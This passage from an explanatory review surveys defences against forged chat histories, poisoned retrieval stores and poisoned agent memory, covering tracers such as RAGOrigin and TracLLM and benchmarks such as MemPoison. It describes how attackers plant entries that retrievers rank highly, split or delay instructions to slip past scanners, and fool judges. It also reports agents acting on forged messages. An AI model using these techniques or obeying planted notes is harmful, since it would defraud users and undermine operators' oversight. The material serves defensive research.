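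They acknowledge part of this, writing that the completeness of their three layers "holds by construction" and that the paper's real contribution lies elsewhere, including in its argument about override instructions. The theorem is still useful as a list of conditions that must hold before an operator can rely on a digest. The most important is that the attacker can't reach where the digests are stored.

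The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and Giovanny and colleagues tested their own software. They set most of their targets before the main runs, published the code and reported the target they missed. But they strengthened the split-claim attacks partway through the study, and they relied on a language model to judge whether a response accepted a false claim. Two people checked 440 of these judgements; one agreed with 97.3% of them and the other with 95.0%.

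### The argument about override instructions

The theorem does not guarantee detection at the instruction layer because, by the informal argument in the previous section, a detector that runs the model on a suspicious prompt exposes itself to the attack. The first step of that argument concerns detectors that don't run the model. Giovanny and colleagues claim that such a detector has no observable difference by which to tell apart two prompts that are worded differently but have the same effect on the model.

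This step is weak because two prompts with different wording are observably different, and if they affect the model in the same way, they should normally get the same verdict. The example of the accountant and the thief who redirect invoices in the same words makes the conclusion easier to defend. Analyzing the words can't tell the two apart, but a reliable record of the sender might. The argument therefore supports the narrower claim that the text of an instruction isn't enough to classify it.

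The tests included several detectors for override instructions. A rule-based filter blocked all 30 override instructions and flagged none of 30 harmless turns, but the sample is small and the filter looks only for set patterns. A language model that checked prompts for such instructions flagged only 103 of the 220 turns that contained one, and wrongly flagged 10 of 220 harmless turns with similar wording. Its errors are consistent with the argument but don't show that a better detector is impossible.

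### What an unchanged record leaves open

A history that passes its digest check may still contain false statements. Signing it doesn't help because, as Saidi writes, "a false claim can be correctly signed."

Computer-checked proofs have this limit too. *PerMIT* (2026) uses them to establish theorems about the integrity of agent memory. One of the theorems assumes that users intend what they approve. If a language model approves things in the user's place, that assumption may be false, and the proof doesn't establish how often the model is right.

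Automatic summaries create a similar problem. When a conversation gets too long for the model's input, many applications have a language model summarise the older turns. The application then stores the summary with a new digest or signature, which shows that the summary hasn't changed since, but not that it matches the original turns. If the summariser leaves out the user's condition that new addresses need a phone call first, the incomplete summary will still pass the check. *MemLineage* (2026) distinguishes between who signed an entry and what the entry was derived from. The system records each entry's sources, so an operator can trace a summary back to particular turns. Someone still has to compare the two, which is possible only if the application has kept the originals.

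Legitimate edits also cause difficulties. *VCT* (2026), which proposes a verifiable format for conversations, points out that users regenerate answers, edit earlier prompts, delete messages and start new branches. A conversation may therefore have no single true history, and an ordinary append-only log cannot represent the branches. An application with a digest check must update the digest after every legitimate edit, or the user's own changes will raise alarms. The 600 conversations without a false alarm contained no such edits, so the false-alarm rate in real use depends on how well an application handles them.

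### Whether models notice edits to their own messages

A model could notice an edit to its earlier replies only from something in the transcript, such as a contradiction between two turns. The evidence is indirect. Giovanny and colleagues report results from an earlier study of theirs, in which the models had no checks. When the software had replaced one of the model's answers with a false one, Gemini accepted the false claim in 0.1% of later turns and GLM in 2.5%. In the other set of rewrites, where the false claim came mainly from the user's description of what the model had said, the rates were 3.6% and 5.6%. When the current prompt contained an order to accept the claim, the rates were 94.0% and 84.2%.

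The models rarely accepted the false claims even without the digest check, so the check hardly changed their behaviour in these conversations. In the first set, GLM accepted the false claims in 2.7% of turns with the check and 2.5% without it. The check made more difference in a separate test of 35 memory-poisoning cases, which Giovanny and colleagues wrote following a published design. The attack success rate fell from 77% to 37%. The check raised an alarm in 21 cases, and the other 14 involved no change to stored text.

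Models would probably resist a realistic forgery less well than the low acceptance rates suggest. Most of the false claims contradicted facts that the models knew well, and the software changed only one answer, so the model's earlier correct answers were still in the transcript. Even so, in the second set, GLM accepted the claim that Kyoto is the legal capital of Japan in 30.9% of turns, though it never accepted the false claims on several other topics. A forged turn about an invoice address wouldn't contradict anything the model knows and might not contradict anything in the conversation.

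Models acted on forged messages far more often in the tests by Kaya and colleagues, where the messages gave instructions or permission. Some models resisted on some tasks. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, never wrote code after a forged assistant message, but it misused the notification tool in every run. The published rates from both studies measure whether a forged turn changed the model's behaviour. They don't measure whether the model detected the forgery, because a model can ignore a false statement without recognising that someone else wrote it.

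## Tracing a wrong answer to planted retrieval entries

A planted entry in a retrieval store usually arrives by the normal route, so a digest check would miss it too. The operator can instead work back from a wrong answer with a tracer, a method for finding the stored texts that caused it. For example, if an employee reports that the company's assistant gave a fraudulent address for supplier invoices, the operator could trace that answer to the entries behind it.

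### PoisonedRAG, the usual test attack

Researchers test most tracers on PoisonedRAG, an attack that makes a system give a chosen false answer to a chosen question. In the systems it attacks, a program called the retriever turns each stored text and each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever then gives the model the K texts most similar to the question, where K is often five. A PoisonedRAG entry therefore has two parts. One resembles the target question, so that the retriever selects the entry, and the other supports the false answer, so that the model repeats it. The attacker knows nothing about the retriever in the black-box version of the attack, but in the white-box version uses the retriever's internals to make the entry rank higher.

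A few planted entries can be enough to make a model give a false answer, even in a collection of millions of texts. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) planted five entries per question in several public collections and counted how often GPT-4o-mini gave the planted answer. The black-box attack succeeded for 96% of questions on Natural Questions (Google searches, 2.7 million Wikipedia texts), 98% on HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts, 5.2 million texts) and 86% on MS-MARCO (Bing searches, 8.8 million texts from web pages).

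### Asking a model to judge each text

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, present a tracer called RAGForensics. It needs the question, the wrong answer and the contents of the store. It sends queries to the retriever and to a language model but doesn't need to see inside either, so it also works with commercial services. It has four steps:

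1. Retrieve the five texts most similar to the question.
2. For each text, ask a language model whether the text tries to induce the reported answer, regardless of whether that answer is correct.
3. Remove the texts that get a "yes" and retrieve again from what is left.
4. Stop when five texts have received a "no".

The repetition matters because some planted entries may rank just below the top five and would replace the deleted ones. With five planted entries and a judge that makes no mistakes, the tracer examines about ten texts, which takes about ten model calls.

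Zhang and colleagues collected 50 successful attacks for each combination of attack and dataset, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Under PoisonedRAG, RAGForensics missed 0% to 3.2% of the planted entries and flagged 0.8% to 2.7% of the harmless texts it examined. About half of the examined texts were planted, so each false-positive rate comes from only about 250 harmless texts. Simpler methods did much worse. One that matched keywords from each text against the wrong answer flagged 29% to 49% of the harmless texts. Another flagged only texts whose wording was more unusual than anything in a normal sample and missed every black-box entry.

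Deleting the flagged texts stopped the false answers on Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, and all but 6% to 12% of them on HotpotQA. But the system then answered only about half of the questions correctly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and 80% on MS-MARCO. Zhang and colleagues raised accuracy to 98% or more by adding a text with the right answer, which requires someone to know that answer already.

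The follow-up, by largely the same group, found a serious weakness in RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang and colleagues tested it against nine attacks, of which five plant a false answer and four make the system refuse to answer. They compared it with their new tracer, RAGOrigin:

| Attacks | Dataset | RAGForensics: planted entries missed | RAGForensics: harmless texts flagged | RAGOrigin: planted entries missed | RAGOrigin: harmless texts flagged |
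|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five false-answer attacks | Natural Questions | 0–1% | 4–5% | 0% | 0–3% |
| Five false-answer attacks | HotpotQA | 0–1% | 2–6% | 0% | 1–2% |
| Four refusal attacks | Natural Questions | 61–80% | 0–2% | 0% | 0–1% |
| Four refusal attacks | HotpotQA | 54–87% | 0–4% | 0% | 0–3% |

After the operator deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged, the refusal attacks still succeeded 56% to 93% of the time on these two datasets. Zhang and colleagues explain that instructions in the planted texts misled the judge. Giovanny and colleagues described the same problem with filters. In the first paper, RAGForensics missed at most 4.7% of the planted entries in two attacks designed to fool it. Those results did not predict how badly it would do against attacks that other researchers had designed.

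### The replay test and its blind spot

Instead of asking a model about a text, an operator can measure the text's effect with a replay test, by removing the text and asking the same question again. (The same test works on notes in an agent's memory, which the next section covers.) Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, give the usual score, which they call leave-one-out:

sᵢ = p(O | T) − p(O | T without Tᵢ)

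Here p(O | T) is the probability that the model produces the output O when its input contains the set of texts T, and Tᵢ is the text being tested. A high score means the wrong answer depends on that text. Computing the score requires a model that reports the probability of a given output. If a service returns only text, the operator can still check whether the answer changes.

The test fails when two planted entries say the same thing. Suppose the assistant retrieves three texts about invoices. A and B are planted and both give the fraudulent address, and C is the company's real procedure. The probabilities, which are invented, are:

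| Texts in the model's input | Probability of the fraudulent address |
|---|---|
| None, or only C | 0 |
| A or B or both, without C | 0.9 |
| A or B or both, with C | 0.9 |

The probability is 0.9 with all three texts in the input. If the operator removes A, B still supplies the fraudulent address, so the probability stays at 0.9 and A scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B scores zero for the same reason. C also scores zero, so the test can't distinguish the planted entries from the honest one.

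Duplicates are normal in these attacks, because the usual PoisonedRAG test plants five entries that support the same answer. They may help explain why AttriBoT, a tool that approximates leave-one-out scores, performed poorly. On Natural Questions, Zhang and colleagues found that it missed 33% to 52% of planted entries, depending on the attack, and flagged 30% to 47% of harmless texts. ContextCite, which removes random sets of texts and fits a linear model to the results, missed 24% to 36% of planted entries and flagged 24% to 36% of harmless texts. Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to both tools' reliance on a single measure of contribution.

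An alternative is to give the model one text at a time, which works when each planted text can produce the wrong answer alone. In the example, A and B would each score 0.9 and C would score zero, which is the right result. The method fails when the answer depends on two texts together. One planted entry might say that supplier invoices go to the Leeds office, while another gives a false address for that office. Neither produces the fraudulent address alone, so both get low scores.

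### Shapley values

Shapley values handle both cases by measuring what a text adds to every possible combination of the other texts. One way to calculate them is to add the texts to an empty input one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each raises the probability of the wrong answer:

| Order | Added by A | Added by B | Added by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
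| A, C, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

Whichever planted entry comes first gets the credit. Each of them comes first in half of the orders, so both end up with 0.45, and the honest text stays at zero. The general formula for n texts is

φ(Tᵢ) = Σ [ |R|! (n − |R| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(R with Tᵢ) − v(R) ]

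where the sum runs over every set R of the other texts, |R| is the number of texts in R, and v(R) is the probability of the wrong answer when the input contains R. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the texts in R come before Tᵢ.

An exact calculation needs the model's probability for every combination of texts. With n texts there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is 32 for five texts and more than a million for 20. For longer inputs, researchers estimate the values from a random sample of orders. Each order takes about n runs of the model, so 20 orders of 200 texts take about 4,000 runs.

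*TracLLM* reduces this with a search over groups. To find the K most influential texts, it divides the input into 2K groups and scores each group as a single text. It keeps the best K groups, splits each in two and repeats until only single texts remain. With 200 texts and K = 5, it starts with ten groups of 20 and needs at most six rounds. At 20 random orders per round, that takes about 1,200 runs instead of 4,000. This is still a lot of computation for a single complaint, though a system that retrieves only five texts doesn't need the search.

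Shapley values also shrink as the number of copies grows. If the attacker in the example had planted five copies instead of two, each would score only 0.18 (0.9 divided by 5). Wang and colleagues deal with this by averaging only the largest increases for each text, such as the top 20%. Each of the five copies comes before the other four in a fifth of the orders, so its score would return to 0.9, and C would remain at zero. *TracLLM* can also combine several scoring methods by taking the highest score for each text.

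Wang and colleagues report that *TracLLM* found 89% of PoisonedRAG entries on Natural Questions. It always returns a fixed number of texts, K, which the operator has to choose without knowing how many entries the attacker planted. If K is five and there are two planted entries, at least three of the returned texts are harmless. TracLLM also searches only the texts that were in the model's input, so it would miss a planted entry that ranked just below the retrieval cutoff. The system might then retrieve that entry once the operator had deleted the others.

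### Token influence and self-reported sources

With access to the model's weights, a tracer can measure influence without replaying anything. It computes the gradient of the wrong answer's probability with respect to each token, which is a word or word fragment in the input. The gradient shows how strongly a small change to that token's embedding would affect the probability. The score for a text is the sum over its tokens:

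score(Tᵢ) = Σ ‖ ∂p(O | T) / ∂eⱼ ‖₁

where eⱼ is the embedding of token j in Tᵢ, and the double bars mean adding up the absolute values. This is much cheaper than thousands of replays, but Wang and colleagues found that gradients are noisy and that these methods trace less accurately than theirs. Commercial services also don't normally give customers the access it requires.

The easiest approach is to ask the model which texts it used. Wang and colleagues warn that a planted instruction can make a model cite the wrong text. In the RAGForensics tests, Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this approach that asked the model to explain its answer. It missed 17% to 33% of PoisonedRAG entries, but at most 1.6% of entries that gave the model a direct instruction. That low miss rate doesn't contradict Wang and colleagues' warning, because those instructions were meant to change the answer, not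 the explanation.

### Combining three signals

To work, a planted entry must be similar to the question and influence the answer. RAGOrigin, the tracer in *Who Taught the Lie?*, looks for both properties. It uses the same information as RAGForensics, plus a small open model that can output probabilities.

The tracer first determines how much of the store to examine. It ranks all the texts by similarity to the question and takes them in batches of five. For each batch, it runs the question through the system's model with only those five texts and checks whether the wrong answer comes back. It stops when half of the batches so far have failed to produce the wrong answer. For example, if only the first batch produces it, the tracer stops after two batches, having examined ten texts. It usually examines at most a few dozen.

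It then gives each text u three scores:

- ES(u) is the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the question.
- SC(u) is the average log-probability that the small model assigns to the words of the question after reading the text. It is higher when the text is about the same subject.
- GC(u) is the average log-probability of the wrong answer after the small model has read the text and the question.

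The tracer rescales each score by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all three are on the same scale. The final responsibility score is their average:

RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3

A clustering algorithm then divides the texts into two groups by score, and the tracer labels the higher-scoring group as planted. The operator doesn't have to choose a threshold or know how many planted entries there are.

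Duplicates don't reduce these scores, because the tracer scores every text separately. RAGOrigin also traced an attack that needs two entries together, even though neither entry would raise GC much alone. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of this attack on five datasets, it missed at most 2% of the planted entries and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the harmless texts. The entries still resembled the question, so the other two scores were probably high enough to identify them. Using only one of the three scores wrongly flagged up to 15% of the harmless texts on Natural Questions.

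Tracing one answer took about two seconds on a machine with eight data-centre GPUs, compared with about 1.3 seconds to answer the question. The calls to GPT-4o-mini cost at most $0.0004, excluding the hardware for the small model. When Zhang and colleagues merged three collections into a store of 16.7 million texts, the error rates stayed at 2% or below.

RAGOrigin's developers also tried three ways of modifying the planted entries to evade it. On Natural Questions, RAGOrigin missed none of the modified entries and flagged at most 4% of the harmless texts. But RAGForensics had also passed its own developers' adaptive tests, so this result needs confirmation from attackers outside the group.

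### Finding the exact words

A stored text can be a long passage with one false sentence in it, and deleting the whole passage loses the rest. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) presents RAGCharacter, which uses replay tests to locate the planted words themselves. It works from a log of the retrieved texts, the exact input and the answer, so it doesn't have to search the store. It needs no access to the model beyond sending it queries.

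The tracer first finds the highest-ranked text that contains the wrong answer, masks the matching words and replays the question. If the wrong answer persists, it masks up to five texts in turn and selects the one whose removal weakens the answer most. Within that text, it tests up to five sentences and then up to 12 phrases. It then halves the phrase with the most effect up to six times to find the shortest piece that affects the answer. If the wrong answer still persists, the tracer keeps that piece masked and starts another round, up to a maximum of three. This limits each round to a few dozen model calls.

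Like any leave-one-out test, masking one text at a time can miss duplicates. The repeated rounds help because the first copy stays masked while the tracer searches for the second. With five full copies, though, three rounds would probably leave two unmasked.

Cui and Liu measure how well the marked characters match the planted ones, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if the tracer marks too little or too much. These are averages over six models:

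| Black-box PoisonedRAG | F1 of RAGCharacter | Share of its marked characters that were harmless | The same share for RAGForensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.88 | 11% | 93% |
| MS-MARCO | 0.81 | 17% | 76% |

RAGForensics marks whole passages by design, so its high share of harmless characters is expected. In a separate comparison on four open models, Cui and Liu adapted RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to mark shorter pieces. The adapted versions had F1 scores of 0.36 and 0.45, respectively, on Natural Questions, compared with 0.89 for RAGCharacter.

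RAGCharacter reports one piece of text that it finds by matching the wording of the wrong answer and another that it finds by masking and replaying. Cui and Liu calculate the F1 score from the first, so the scores are weaker evidence about the replay tests than they seem. They also trace only answers that match a planted answer, which makes matching easier. A planted entry that led the model to a false conclusion without stating it would be a harder test, and perhaps a more realistic one.

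### Someone has to notice first

All these tracers start from an answer that someone already considers wrong. In the experiments, the researchers knew the planted answers and selected the cases where the attack had worked. But a user who asks where to send an invoice usually doesn't know the answer and has no reason to doubt a plausible address. Even with a perfect tracer, if one in 20 recipients of the fraudulent address reported it, an average of 20 people would get it before the first report.

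Late reports also cause practical problems, but some seem manageable. RAGOrigin's error rates stayed at or below 3% when Zhang and colleagues added ten relevant texts per question between the wrong answer and the trace, and also when the user reported the answer in different words. If the attacker removed the planted entries before the trace, however, a tracer that searches the current store could not find them, though a log like the one RAGCharacter uses would still contain their text.

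Sometimes there is no wrong answer to report because the attacked system declines to answer. Cui and Liu found that gpt-5-mini, under five attacks, declined to answer 88% to 97% of the questions and gave a planted answer to only about 3% to 10%. The small open model Gemma gave the planted answer 86% to 95% of the time on Natural Questions. Newer models may repeat fewer planted claims, but an assistant that keeps replying "I don't know" is also failing, and RAGCharacter then has no wrong answer to match. RAGOrigin can trace refusals if someone recognises them as a sign of an attack rather than a gap in the store.

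Screening every answer automatically would reduce the dependence on reports. RevPRAG does this by training a classifier on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while it generates text. The classifier learns to distinguish answers based on planted texts from ordinary answers. Cui and Liu classify RevPRAG as a detector, not a method for removing planted text, so the operator would still need to find the entry. Reading activations also requires access to the model's internals, which RAGForensics and RAGOrigin were designed to work without.

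A screen would also need a very low false-positive rate. If one answer in 10,000 came from a planted entry, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 1% would raise about 100 false alarms for every real one. Passing these alarms to RAGOrigin could lead it to flag legitimate texts as planted, because its clustering step always produces a higher-scoring group, even if none of the texts is planted.

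### Honest documents that are wrong

A company's store may contain an old procedure with an outdated address. If the assistant repeats the address, a tracer will probably flag the procedure because it caused the wrong answer. The judge in RAGForensics checks only whether a text supports the reported answer. RAGOrigin and *TracLLM* measure similarity and influence, and an honest mistake can score high on both. Wang and colleagues present a similar case as a success. Google's AI search summaries had advised people to put glue in pizza sauce, and *TracLLM* traced the advice to a joke in a Reddit comment, which nobody had planted to attack the system.

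The low false-positive rates in the experiments may not hold for other retrieval stores, because the harmless texts in the experiments had little chance of supporting the wrong answer. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, a language model made up the false answers, so few honest documents would have contained them. In a store full of outdated price lists and policies, many honest documents could support a wrong answer.

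Both RAGForensics and RAGOrigin include a check for errors that no attacker caused. For RAGForensics, Zhang and colleagues suggest deleting the flagged texts and asking the question again. If the same wrong answer comes back, they conclude that the model was at fault. RAGOrigin's check is to ask the model the question without any retrieved texts and see whether it makes the same mistake. In a test with no attack and 100 wrong answers per dataset, this check correctly identified 97% of the errors.

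These checks distinguish the model's own errors from errors that come from the retrieval store, but they can't distinguish an attack from an honest mistake. Deleting the old procedure would remove the wrong address, and a model that never saw the procedure wouldn't have given that address, so both checks would flag the procedure as planted. The 97% probably reflects collections with few misleading documents, so most of the errors were the model's own.

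An attacker can exploit the tracer by reporting a correct answer as wrong. The tracer would then identify the legitimate documents that support the answer, and the operator might delete them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to such reports and recommend that a person check the result before the operator deletes anything. A provenance record would help that person decide, because an address that an unknown account added last week is more suspicious than one in a procedure the finance department wrote years ago.

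## Finding dormant instructions in an agent's memory

An agent's memory system may rewrite, merge or copy notes after every session, whereas documents in a retrieval store usually keep their wording until someone edits them. By the time an agent acts on an instruction planted through an email, the note containing that instruction may look quite different from the email.

### Following an instruction from the email to the harmful act

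*MemoryDojo* measures what happens to a planted instruction at each step. In 93 of its 155 sequences of sessions, the agent does one kind of work (office tasks, travel, banking or messaging), and 31 mix all four. The other 31 use the same mixed tasks but start with about 48 sessions of harmless conversation already in the agent's memory.

Yang and colleagues put the hostile text into one tool result and take four main measurements:

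- Insertion: whether a language model finds any trace of the hostile text in memory after that session.
- Retrieval: the share of later sessions in which the memory system supplies at least one note with planted content.
- Task-level reach: the share of later sessions in which the agent carries out the attacker's objective.
- Run-level reach: the share of runs in which the agent does so at least once after the first exposure.

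Suppose an agent completes two runs with ten later sessions each and commits one harmful act in total. Task-level reach is 1/20, or 5%, which measures how likely an operator is to see harm in a randomly chosen session. Run-level reach is 1/2, or 50%, which measures how likely the attacker is to succeed eventually.

In the 93 single-domain sequences, the five memory systems gave these results:

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted content | Share of those sessions with a harmful act | Runs with at least one later harmful act |
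|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 23% | 46% |
| Memora | 86% | 24% | 39% |
| Letta | 65% | 24% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 14% | 15% |
| Graphiti | 33% | 23% | 25% |

Four of the systems posed about the same risk once planted content reached the agent, and differed mainly in how often they retrieved that content. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the hostile text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left it out. A scan of the storage would have found hostile text that the agent didn't receive.

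The opposite happened with Memora. Its search returned 12 facts, none of which was the hostile text, but Memora also supplied seven session records linked to those facts, and one of the records contained it. A scanner that checked only the search results would have missed it. An operator therefore needs to check both the storage and the final text given to the model.

Planted content had less effect when the memory was already full of harmless conversation. Memora retrieved it in 44% of later sessions instead of 74%, and Letta's task-level reach fell from 14% to zero. But the agent using Memora still committed at least one harmful act in 45% of runs, though in only about 5% of later sessions. An operator who looked at a few of those sessions would probably have seen nothing wrong.

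Yang and colleagues also had a language model revise the hostile texts using feedback from practice runs. Task-level reach rose in all five systems, for example from 15% to 46% in Letta, but immediate harmful acts became less common in three of them. With Graphiti, these acts fell from 23% to 4% of runs, while run-level reach rose from 25% to 30%. A monitor that watches only the session in which the hostile text arrives would therefore have less to detect, even though the attack does more harm later.

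None of these percentages is a detection rate, because the language model that looked for planted content had the hostile text to compare with. A real scanner has to recognise planted content without that text. Yang and colleagues did not test any defences.

### Copies that survive a deletion

Yang and colleagues separate original entries from copies by comparing the memory before and after the session with the hostile text. Any new or changed entry with planted content is an original. Any other entry where planted content later appears is a copy. A copy may be a new note or an older, harmless one that the memory system has since rewritten.

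*MemoryDojo* leaves retrieved notes out of the session record it saves to memory, so the software can't simply save the same note again. Copies still formed in all five systems. An application that saves its entire input, including the retrieved notes, would probably produce more copies.

The revised hostile texts spread further than the first versions. Of the sessions that retrieved planted content, 37% to 63% retrieved at least one copy, compared with 18% to 40% for the first versions. The original entry usually came up too. With Graphiti, though, 18% of these sessions retrieved only copies, so deleting the original after the copies had formed would not have protected them.

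Deleting the original early is much more effective, because the copies are made from it. An operator who learns which session brought in the hostile text could compare snapshots of the memory from before and after that session to find the originals. The operator could then list every later session that retrieved one of them, inspect the notes those sessions wrote or changed, and repeat the process for any copies. This requires old snapshots and a log of retrievals, and it could still miss copies that the memory system made while reorganising its notes in the background.

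### Scanning notes before they cause harm

An operator wants to find a dormant instruction before the agent acts on it. A scanner can check a note when the agent saves it, while it is in storage, or when the memory system retrieves it.

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison of such checks in *MemPoison*. They wrote 1,227 test cases and ran them on ten models with three kinds of memory. In each case, the attacker gets content into the agent's memory through a user message, a tool result or another agent. The targeted agent later receives an ordinary request, and the attack succeeds if it responds as the attacker intended. Some cases plant a single openly false entry, some split the content across several entries, and some plant a dormant instruction that applies only in a particular situation, such as preparing a monthly report.

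| Defence | Success of single entries | Success of split entries | Success of dormant instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 52% | 77% |
| Consistency check on each new note | 5% | 23% | 28% |
| Language model that judges each new note | 12% | 22% | 19% |
| PromptGuard, a classifier for prompt injection | 13% | 30% | 35% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 41% | 20% | 54% |
| Ranking of notes by the reliability of their source | 44% | 17% | 72% |
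| Combined defence | 4% | 12% | 14% |

Gao and colleagues conclude that checks made when an agent saves a note have a "structural" blind spot, because the note can be harmless then and harmful later. Their results support a weaker claim. The consistency check worked best on single entries, but the language-model judge still prevented three-quarters of the dormant-instruction attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Some dormant instructions are apparently suspicious enough to recognise before they have done anything.

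These defences did little damage to ordinary work. When no content had been planted, the agents responded correctly in 94.4% of cases with no defence and in 93% to 94% with each defence in the table. That suggests the defences rarely removed a note the agent needed, though these figures don't measure the share of harmless notes they blocked. The test cases were fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapts the wording to the filter would probably do better, as with input-side defences.

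In *MemPoison*, the PromptGuard classifier reduced overall attack success from 63% to 28%, which is hard to reconcile with other findings. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) reports that existing defences against prompt injection do not cover memory poisoning, and Rassul and Rashid found that a later version of PromptGuard caught only about 1% of the injections in their tests. The wording of the test cases may account for much of the difference, so an operator should test such a classifier on realistic notes before relying on it.

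A check also has to be in the right place. In *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), Leong made 2,520 attack runs, and the agent saved the planted rule in all of them. None of the defences stopped this, because none examined the call to the tool that saves notes. According to the tool's description, the agent was supposed to save organisational rules and compliance requirements, so it was behaving normally when it saved a false rule.

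Some defences check notes at retrieval instead. *MIND* (2026) presents a filter that is faster than asking a large language model to review every retrieved note, which matters because an agent may retrieve notes many times in one session. On a set of reasoning questions, the filter took about a fifth less time than a language-model reviewer and reduced two measures of attack success from 46.7% to 19.6% and from 72.8% to 33.9%. It still let through a substantial share of the attacks.

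A single scan of an agent's memory may be too early to find an attack. Homeland Security Newswire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks on agents with memory. Attacks that changed the agent's behaviour slowly, or waited for a trigger, could escape checks of individual steps until their effects appeared in later interactions. An operator would therefore need to rescan the memory as new notes arrive.

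### Notes worded as ordinary facts

Many planted notes contain no instruction. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge et al., 2026) describes a document that presents a harmful practice as the normal procedure on a company's network. The agent stores this as network policy. The paper describes the text as "indistinguishable from legitimate content" when it comes in.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) gives an even simpler example. An email says that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent saves the new address. When the user later asks the agent to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. The wording of the saved note doesn't show whether it is true. Across five agent designs and four models, planted content of this general kind entered memory in about 98% of attempts, and about 60% of attempts to activate it succeeded.

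If the memory already contains the old address, a contradiction check can detect that the new note conflicts with it, and the system can hold the new note until someone confirms it. But a genuine change of address causes the same conflict, so the check can only identify notes that need confirmation. If the attacker invents a new supplier, there may be no earlier note to contradict.

Another kind of check, used by A-MemGuard, compares the reasoning that related memories lead to and treats an outlier as suspicious. This suits memories of how the agent solved earlier tasks. Torres and colleagues argue that it doesn't work for memories of facts, such as an email address, because they have no chain of reasoning to compare.

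Attacks on reasoning memories can also look harmless. The best-known is MINJA, from *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). The attacker has no access to the memory, but asks questions that lead the agent to save misleading reasoning and later apply it to other requests. The agent saved the attacker's records more than 90% of the time, whether the memory held 25 or 100 harmless queries.

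*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) notes that the developers of the MINJA attack tested it mostly under idealised conditions. It also reports their explanation that content moderation failed because the attacker's questions contain plausible reasoning and nothing harmful in context. Gao and colleagues later tried moderation and memory sanitisation methods from Sunil and colleagues on their own cases. Overall attack success fell from 63% to 31% with moderation and 27% with sanitisation, so such methods catch some planted notes, at least when the notes are of a different kind from MINJA's.

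### Provenance records and risk scores

Since a note's wording may reveal nothing, a scanner can also check the record of where the note came from. The security company Forcepoint proposes combining several such signals into a risk score for each note. The signals include source metadata and contradiction checks, according to TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts*. IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* adds that the system could reject or quarantine a high-risk note, mark it as untrusted or ask the user to confirm it.

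Forcepoint describes the score as a heuristic, so someone would have to choose the signals and the threshold and then measure the false alarms. Users who get too many requests for confirmation would also learn to approve them without reading.

*MemPoison* suggests that source information is useful but not sufficient. Ranking notes by the reliability of their source reduced the success rate of split entries from 52% to 17% but barely affected single entries. A likely reason is that a split attack fails if any necessary piece drops out of the search results, while a single entry needs only one place in them.

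The record of where a memory entry came from must also be kept when the system rewrites the entry. In Help Net Security's *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Idan Habler, a security researcher at Cisco, uses the term "trust laundering" for mixing untrusted data with trusted data. Suppose a summary combines the user's own preferences with a claim from an outside email. If the system records only that the assistant wrote the summary, the claim seems more credible even though no one has checked it. A record of each entry's sources, like the one MemLineage keeps, would show where the claim came from. Habler also recommends giving notes expiry dates, which would limit how long an undetected instruction stays in memory.

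### Instructions split across harmless notes

To get past a scanner that examines one note at a time, an attacker can split an instruction into harmless pieces, as Giovanny and colleagues did with false claims in a conversation. In the invoice case, one note might mention that the company has two addresses for invoices, another that staff now prefer the second, and a third might give that address.

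Splitting an attack has a drawback for the attacker, because the memory system has to retrieve all the pieces together. In *MemPoison*, averaged over models, memory designs and write-time defences, 39% of split attacks got their pieces into memory but the system didn't retrieve all of them for the later request. When it did retrieve them all, they caused the harmful response 84% of the time. Improving the memory system's search could therefore make split attacks more successful, even as it makes the agent more useful.

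Gao and colleagues use replay tests to examine how planted notes work together. Let Δᵢ be the change in the response when they remove note i, and Δᵢⱼ the change when they remove notes i and j together. Their interaction measure is

Ωᵢⱼ = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

Suppose a full change counts as 1 and the harmful response needs both notes. Removing either note stops the response, and so does removing both, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the notes are duplicates, removing one changes nothing but removing both stops the response, so Ω = 0 + 0 − 1 = −1. The sign distinguishes pieces of one instruction from copies of it. In the split cases, Ω averaged 0.176.

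This calculation also implies that an instruction split across several notes should be easier to find after a harmful act than before it. A scanner detects nothing wrong with any single piece, but the harm doesn't recur when the run is replayed without a necessary piece. The reverse is true of duplicate notes, because a scanner can check each copy separately, but the usual replay test removes only one copy and leaves the others in place.

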